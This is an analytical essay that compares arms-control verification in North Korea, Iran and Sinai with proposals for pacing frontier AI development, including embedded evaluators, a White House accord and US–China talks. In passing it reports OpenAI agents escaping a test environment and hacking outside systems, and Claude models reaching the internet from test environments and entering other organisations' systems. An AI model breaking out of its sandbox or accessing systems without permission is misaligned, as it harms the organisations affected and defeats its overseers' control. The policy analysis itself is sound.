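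IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon watched the North Koreans remove the seals and turn off the cameras, so there was no detection delay. But North Korea expected to have its reactor running within one or two months, and it already had the stored fuel. Its opponents could have stopped it only by offering a new deal or going to war. Immediate detection gained them very little time in this case.

North Korea's uranium work was the breach that ended the exchange, although the Americans may have overestimated how far the work had progressed. By 2007 American intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme had continued. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, at the site where it had once made reactor fuel. The programme was real by 2010, but its condition in 2002 remains unclear.

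North Korea blamed Washington's "hostile policy". KEDO's lateness does not excuse a secret enrichment programme, but it gave North Korea a reason to want a second route to the bomb. Stopping the oil is also open to criticism, because it punished North Korea for cheating on uranium by ending the shipments it received in return for the plutonium freeze, which was working. But carrying on as before would have rewarded a partner that had apparently cheated. The freeze had one lasting effect, because the two larger reactors decayed during it and North Korea never finished them.

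### Iran's bargain and its five dates

Iran agreed to a different kind of exchange in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which it concluded on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. *Annex V* of the agreement set out the sequence of steps.

| Stage | Date | Iran's step | The other side's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | Accepts the text | Accepts the text and takes it to the UN Security Council |
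| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | Starts removing centrifuges | Prepares the legal orders to lift sanctions |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | Has made its main cuts, which the IAEA confirms | Lifts most nuclear-related sanctions |
| Transition Day | By 18 October 2023 | Seeks to ratify stronger inspection rules | Ends most of the remaining nuclear-related sanctions |
| Termination Day | By 18 October 2025 | Keeps to the limits that run longer | Closes the case in the Security Council |

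Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) gives the last two dates as the latest possible. Implementation Day had no fixed date, and sanctions relief would begin only when the IAEA reported that Iran had made its cuts. Opinio Juris (2015) estimated that Implementation Day would come about six months after Adoption Day, but Iran needed only three. Iran had good reason to hurry, because it got nothing substantial until it finished.

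Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and was allowed to enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. The rest were at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, where it agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years. It reduced its stock of low-enriched uranium from around ten tonnes to 300 kilograms, mainly by shipping the excess to Russia, and agreed to enrich no further than 3.67 per cent. It filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

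The surplus centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring, according to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*. Iran could therefore put them back into use, but inspectors would see it.

American officials measured the deal's effect by *breakout time*, the time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that the deal lengthened it from two or three months to about a year, because Iran would have fewer centrifuges and would start from a smaller stock of enriched uranium. Building a usable weapon would take additional time. Other governments would therefore have most of a year to respond, provided that Iran used the plants they knew about.

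### What the inspectors saw in Iran

The IAEA could watch Iran's declared enrichment plants every day. It could also monitor centrifuge-part workshops for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. These rules responded to the weakness that had hurt the North Korean deal. To enrich uranium in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden plant, hidden centrifuges and a hidden source of uranium.

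If the inspectors suspected an undeclared site, they could ask to visit it. Iran could argue for up to 24 days before it had to let them in or break the deal. A commission of the parties would settle the dispute, and the United States and its European partners held five of the eight votes. Uranium leaves traces that last far longer than 24 days, but a team can remove much of the equipment from an explosives test in that time, and computer simulations of a bomb leave nothing for an inspector to find.

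The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. It had much less evidence about work on the weapon itself. In 2018 Israel removed an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors later found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared. The particles showed that Iran's account of its past was incomplete, but they appeared to come from work done before the deal and did not show that Iran had broken the new limits.

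### The American exit and what followed

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles and that it gave Iran money to spend on armed groups abroad. The monitor was still reporting that Iran had kept the limits. The exchange therefore ended because the United States stopped keeping its side, although supporters of the decision could reply that the deal had only postponed the problem.

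Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, hoping the Europeans could make up for the lost trade. From mid-2019 it reversed its concessions in steps, usually about 60 days apart, and said it would return to compliance if the sanctions were lifted. It first exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium, then the limit on enrichment level, and later resumed work at Fordow. In February 2021 it ended the extra inspections, and in April it began enriching to 60 per cent. By early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

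In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed the plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

Under the 2015 deal, Britain, France and Germany could still complain to the Security Council, as could any other party. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. The three European countries started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected their return and treated the UN resolution as having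 expired on 18 October, the planned Termination Day. At the start of 2026, inspectors still could not say how much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had survived the bombing or where it was.

Iran had given up stocks and machines that took years to rebuild, while the United States could cancel its concession with a signature. The provision for restoring UN sanctions protected other countries against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no comparable protection against American withdrawal except to start enriching again. AI developers would be in Iran's position if they slowed down in return for a government benefit that the next government could withdraw.

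### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

If inspections can reveal cheating, one would expect rivals to agree on arms limits more often than they do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the rarity of these agreements to a transparency–security trade-off, in which a country has to show its rival enough to prove that it is complying, but what it shows may also help the rival attack it.

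Their model has two states. A is the monitor, and B might arm. In each period they divide something worth 1, and A can offer B a larger share in return for not arming. If B secretly invests in arms, it pays a cost *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if B admits inspectors. Future payoffs count slightly less than present ones, by a factor *δ*. B will comply only if:

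δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the surplus the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most A can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new arms than if A caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, because A stops paying if it detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and the arms become known. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating.

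Suppose, using invented numbers, that *δ* is close enough to 1 to ignore, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 20 and *G* is 80. Cheating is then worth 7 to B, and A can deter it with a 28 per cent chance of detection in each period. If the new arms are twice as valuable, so that *G* is 160, A needs a 72 per cent chance. Better spying may be enough to reach 28 per cent, but reaching 72 per cent may require inspectors on the ground.

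Inspectors bring in a further condition:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *W(τ)* is what A could expect from war or an arms race after inspecting B that closely. *N* is what B could expect from conflict once it had the new arms, and *V* is what B gets if its attempt to arm fails and there is no deal. The right-hand side is the whole value of lasting peace. The deal has to leave A at least as well off as if it exploited what it had learned, and B at least as well off as if it accepted one period's offer, shut out the inspectors and armed. No deal is possible if satisfying both states would take more than the whole value of peace.

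Closer inspection raises *W(τ)*, so there is a limit to how much B can safely reveal. If A needs a 72 per cent chance of detection, but anything above 50 per cent would tempt it to attack, no level of inspection makes a deal possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for banned weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself, because the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security service that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

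Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

The American–Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s succeeded after negotiators reduced what inspectors would learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

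Much of this evidence comes from officials' private papers, so it is good evidence of what they feared but weaker evidence of how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off need not have caused all of those races. They chose their three settings to vary the conditions rather than sampling negotiations at random.

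The theory does fit the design of the Iran deal. Inspectors had close access to reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran could not safely open those bases because visits might have helped the United States choose targets. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed sites that the IAEA had inspected for years. The inspections may not have helped them, since foreign governments had known about Natanz and Fordow before the deal. But the next government that considers admitting inspectors will remember the bombing.

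Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. The Multinational Force and Observers does something close to this in Sinai. This depends on both sides trusting the monitor to keep everything else secret, and American infiltration of the inspections in Iraq gave other governments a reason for distrust.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly the civilian version could be converted to military use. *Integration* is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. If they use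 it widely, an inspector who checks one use may learn secrets about many others.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies. Some of them changed character over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Possible if states restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence: warships, tanks, aircraft (16 cases) |
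| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with close inspections: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, later satellites (5 cases) |

Satellites provide their clearest evidence, because the same technology moved from the best position for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. In 1967 the two superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had come to rely on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American space shuttle, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress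 that inspections would reveal too much.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. A reprocessing plant looks the same whatever its owner intends, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments can tolerate these visits because they reveal little about the rest of the country's army or economy, which helps to explain why North Korea and Iran accepted inspectors. Sinai is the opposite case on both counts. Tanks are easy to recognise, but armies use them for many purposes and keep them near other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe cite the treaty's zones as a way of limiting what inspectors see.

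Their categories are broad enough that producing nuclear material counts as a single technology, even though the two routes to a bomb differ greatly in how easily a country can hide them. The Agreed Framework suited a reactor but failed over centrifuges. The two researchers also scored the technologies themselves, as either high or low, and only two of the 29 cases fall in the category with the best prospects. The treaty banning biological weapons looks like a counterexample, since it covers a technology in the dead zone. They count it in favour of the theory because nobody can verify it properly, but by that reasoning neither a treaty nor the lack of one would count against them.

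Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they give different reasons why the superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to freeze them in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had moved into underground silos, so they no longer looked like rockets for space exploration. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it would be difficult to show which mattered more.

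Neither theory explains much about why the Iran deal ended, because the inspections were working when the United States left. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Iran and the United States both had reasons to make a deal in 2015, but three years later a new American president judged those reasons differently.

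Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technology rather than whether they possess it. Outsiders can observe an attack more easily than a capability, but only after the attack has caused harm.

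## AI companies' promises to hold back, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 several AI companies promised to stop training a model if it reached a set level of danger. None of these promises depended on what a rival did, and companies weakened several of them as the models became more capable. In 2026 the companies began to talk about slowing down together, and Anthropic took some steps alone. In terms of the ten-slice exchange, A has handed over one or two slices without first agreeing with B on what B will give in return.

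### The pause clauses

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls the first policy of its kind, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were. It committed Anthropic to pausing training if a model reached a level for which the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with danger levels of their own. Anthropic counted more than 16 companies with commitments to safety plans by the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

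A promise like this commits a company to pull back even if its rival does not, which is the company's worst outcome in the payoff table. Such a promise was easy to make in 2023, when the danger levels still looked distant. *Coordinated Pausing* had proposed that rivals join a pause, but no company could make them do so through its own policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their promises. OpenAI's revised policy of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training even if competitors continued.

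Later in 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for much stricter control of AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers had campaigned on AI risk themselves, so they were not neutral, but they worked largely from published policies that anyone can compare.

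OpenAI still had a pause clause in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment. Its policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which it has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the escape might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. The company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. It also paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

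OpenAI may have done everything its clause required, but outsiders could not tell, because OpenAI itself decided whether the clause applied and it had to stop. Nobody had a right under OpenAI's policy comparable to the one in Sinai, where either country can demand an inspection and get one within 48 hours.

### A conditional promise and a petition

In June 2026 Anthropic replaced its old promise with a conditional one. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that developers worldwide had stopped or slowed, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* reprints the passage and mocks it, on the grounds that the whole US economy now depends on AI continuing to advance.

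This was closer to the Sinai model than the 2023 policy had been, because it linked one developer's restraint to another's. But Anthropic only said what it expected to do, without specifying how much it would slow down, which companies counted as near the frontier or how much proof it would need. Egypt and Israel, by contrast, had agreed on limits of 7,000 men and 30 tanks. The worldwide condition also meant that a single laboratory in China could release Anthropic from its promise.

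The employees' statement of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", was an attempt to get those means of verification built. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories Nolan names include Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

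The statement did not ask any company to slow down, so it was easy to sign, and a signature showed little about what the signatory's company would do if the tools existed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Pachocki went further in early September, writing in his essay *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A few days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at that point. Two days after the essay, it revealed that it had an even more powerful model. Pachocki may well have meant what he wrote, but a rival watching OpenAI's products would have seen no sign of a slowdown.

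### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, proposing that evaluators be embedded in AI companies. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls embedding them the key step in verifying any promise about pace.

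Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. He outlined several possible levels of agreement with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, also said that AI development needed to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

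The US government was less welcoming. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. President Trump also objected to a slowdown.

Amodei's rivals gave nothing up by agreeing with him, so their replies were weak evidence of what they would do. OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing was slightly stronger evidence. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not leave it short of money to train models.

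### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies.

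The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

| Layer | Who carries it out | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitors capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stops models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds |
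| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions that laws might follow but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

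None of the four layers slows AI development. A company could comply with all of them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The external audit could still help with a later agreement on pace, because it would get all the signatories used to letting an outsider in, much as Egypt and Israel got used to the American camp in Sinai.

The layers overlap, which helps when one of them fails. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team can do its job and still fail because nobody above it acts. An auditor or a committee of directors can also take up such a warning, but only if they are willing to.

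### What the evaluators found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was the first evaluator to get employee-like access at Anthropic. Anthropic announced this on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Six METR employees had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They started on 12 August, a month before Amodei announced the commitment in his essay, and worked there until 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing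 and the use of AI.

Anthropic had called more loudly than any other company for a slower pace, but METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Outsiders could not check the estimate properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state how large it thought the risk was, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them.

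Anthropic said the deleted material could have helped other AI developers move faster. Companies face the trade-off between transparency and security too, because the evidence that proves a laboratory has slowed down may also be useful to its rivals in speeding up their own work. METR's arrangement is fairly close to the compliance-only monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggested, but it works only if competitors trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence.

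METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider could thus question whether a danger level had been reached, which nobody had been able to do at OpenAI in July. METR still had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

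### The steps of November

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced several measures. Some news reports described them as a pause in training, others as a pause in releases. Anthropic had paused both, but for different models.

Anthropic postponed the training of its next-generation model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and make the model's files harder to steal. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse them, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that no incident had prompted the postponement, only a wish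 "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

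The most novel measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to observe a similar but longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had earlier compared the company to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes slowing to 50 when he ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If it took six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step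 and an experiment.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful even if it is too short. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to pacing is that nobody knows what it means in practice. A rival can match a 14-day wait, or offer 20 days if Anthropic will do the same, but it cannot match a step that nobody has defined. The first Sinai agreement was also modest, but each side knew exactly what the other had promised.

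Anthropic asked for nothing of that kind in return. It hoped its example would nudge other companies towards a larger slowdown, an approach Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei writes that companies soon take more interest in a responsible practice when recruits turn them down and tell them it was the reason they chose Anthropic. This may well work for practices that attract staff and customers. It is less likely to work for a delay, because a rival that ignores the delay gains six weeks. Amodei notes that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a typical lead.

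### A draft law

Amodei also proposed five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block both releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside each company, and the waiting period would apply to every company. If a model reached a set capability threshold without matching gains in safety, the company would have to stop training or deploying it.

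This last principle resembles the pause clauses of 2023, except that someone other than the company would enforce it. Johnson reports that Amodei considered limiting the computing power available for AI research but preferred to block training, because that gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was necessary.

A law would solve the first-mover problem among American companies because it would make them all slow down at once, without having to trust one another. By early December the proposal was still only an outline in an essay, and it would not bind developers in China.

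### Who could check, and how quickly could a company change its mind?

Anthropic had already held a model back before the November measures. In the spring of 2026 it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it considered the model too powerful, according to a June article in Tom's Hardware. In October it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. By then it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

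The table lists the main cases. The two right-hand columns are estimates.

| Measure | Who could check it | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public | Anyone, as regards public release | A day |
| OpenAI deactivates and encrypts its escaped prototype | OpenAI | Hours, if it kept the files and the key |
| OpenAI pauses parts of its frontier development | OpenAI | A day |
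| Anthropic suspends internet access in internal evaluations | Anthropic and its embedded evaluators | Minutes |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Anyone | A day |
| Anthropic postpones training by at least six weeks | Anthropic and its embedded evaluators | A day, but the lost weeks are gone |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Anthropic and its embedded evaluators | Minutes |
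| Anthropic moves more than 100 staff to safety and security | Anthropic, its embedded evaluators and the staff themselves | Weeks |

Amodei worries most about a model helping to build its successor, which can happen inside a company without the model ever going on sale. The public can easily check whether a company has released a model, but that matters least for this danger. Only people inside Anthropic can see whether it keeps to its 14-day wait, and nobody could verify a matching promise from its rivals until they admit evaluators with similar access.

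Almost every measure is also much easier to reverse than a withdrawal from the Sinai passes. That is tolerable while the measures are this small. If Anthropic broke its 14-day promise, it would gain at most two weeks, and a competitor that found out a month later would not have lost the race. The risk would grow with the size of the step. A developer that had held back for a year could not accept a rival secretly resuming work and going undetected for a month.

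The restrictions that a company could not lift by itself came from the US government. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes this as a system with few rules and little transparency, which makes it a poor model for an agreement. But it showed that Washington can hold back two competitors at nearly the same time, so that neither has to go first.

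### Could the companies simply slow down?

A common objection is that the companies do not need a framework because, as ABC News points out, they could in theory slow down at any time. Trump's adviser David Sacks took a similar line when he welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of asking for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

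The usual reply to critics is that a company that slows down alone loses its lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic's November delay supports the critics to some extent, since the company slowed down without a law, an agreement or a promise from anyone else, and its shares still rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened.

One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that a six-week delay would make little difference. A year's delay would matter more. The objection is therefore strong against a company that claims it can do nothing, but much weaker against one that takes small steps and says it can take larger ones only if other companies do too.

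### Who would write the rules?

Other critics doubt that the leading companies should design the restraints on their own industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already has. The French developer Mistral made a related complaint to Axios about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The Toda Peace Institute raises a similar objection about countries, arguing that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on this scale and that the United Nations should have a central role.

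Amodei's draft law addresses some of this. It would give the power to block a model to government agencies or evaluators they license, and it would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably have asked for protection from such lawsuits. But Anthropic wrote the first draft, and the firms and countries outside the talks had no part in it.

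### Are the evaluators independent?

Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company have no such backing. He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth as much as the employees they worked beside, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the company's funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on those funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

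Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR says it took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although the company supplied free use of its models. In May 2026 METR (2026) also criticised part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, writing that it did not "adequately support its conclusion", partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and poorly framed survey.

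These reviews are good evidence that METR has not become a mouthpiece, at least so far. They do not address Karpf's point about legal force. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. In Sinai, neither Egypt nor Israel alone could dismiss the monitors. AI companies could copy this by signing a joint contract that stops any single company from removing the evaluators.

### Antitrust law

Such a contract might be challenged under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to limit what they produce. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

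Amodei had asked for government support partly for this reason. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Altman's statement that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption partly supports their view, at least where a company acts on its own or the companies only share methods for making models safer.

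Pacing is harder to defend. A sequenced withdrawal relies on offers like "We will delay our next model by six weeks if you delay yours", which is close to an agreement between competitors to restrict output. A company takes less legal risk if it announces a delay alone and unconditionally, as Anthropic did in November, but then its rivals have no particular reason to respond. A legally required waiting period for every frontier developer would avoid this difficulty, because companies don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law.

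## The United States and China: the talks of 2026 and proposed staged agreements

A law that made every American developer wait would not bind Chinese developers, so slowing both would take an agreement between their governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 with AI on the agenda. By early December they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about accidents and, by the American account, to keep humans in charge of military decisions. They had not agreed to slow development or to limit how capable any model may become.

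### What the presidents agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh item sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange in November, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The other items include tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. None of the eight restricts what AI systems either country may train, release or use.

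ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. The White House text calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the exchange will happen "by November" rather than in November. These differences have no practical effect yet, because neither country has given anything up, but they could cause disputes in an agreement that set limits. In 1974 Nixon had Meir and Sadat sign identical letters so that neither could later claim to have accepted a different number of tanks.

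Washington and Beijing left their May summit with different ideas of what they had agreed. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". The ambiguity helps two leaders who want a friendly summit, but under an arms agreement it would soon lead each side to think the other was cheating.

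The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the two governments should discuss pacing AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts told the Associated Press that working groups could still stop problems from escalating, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

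### The incident channel

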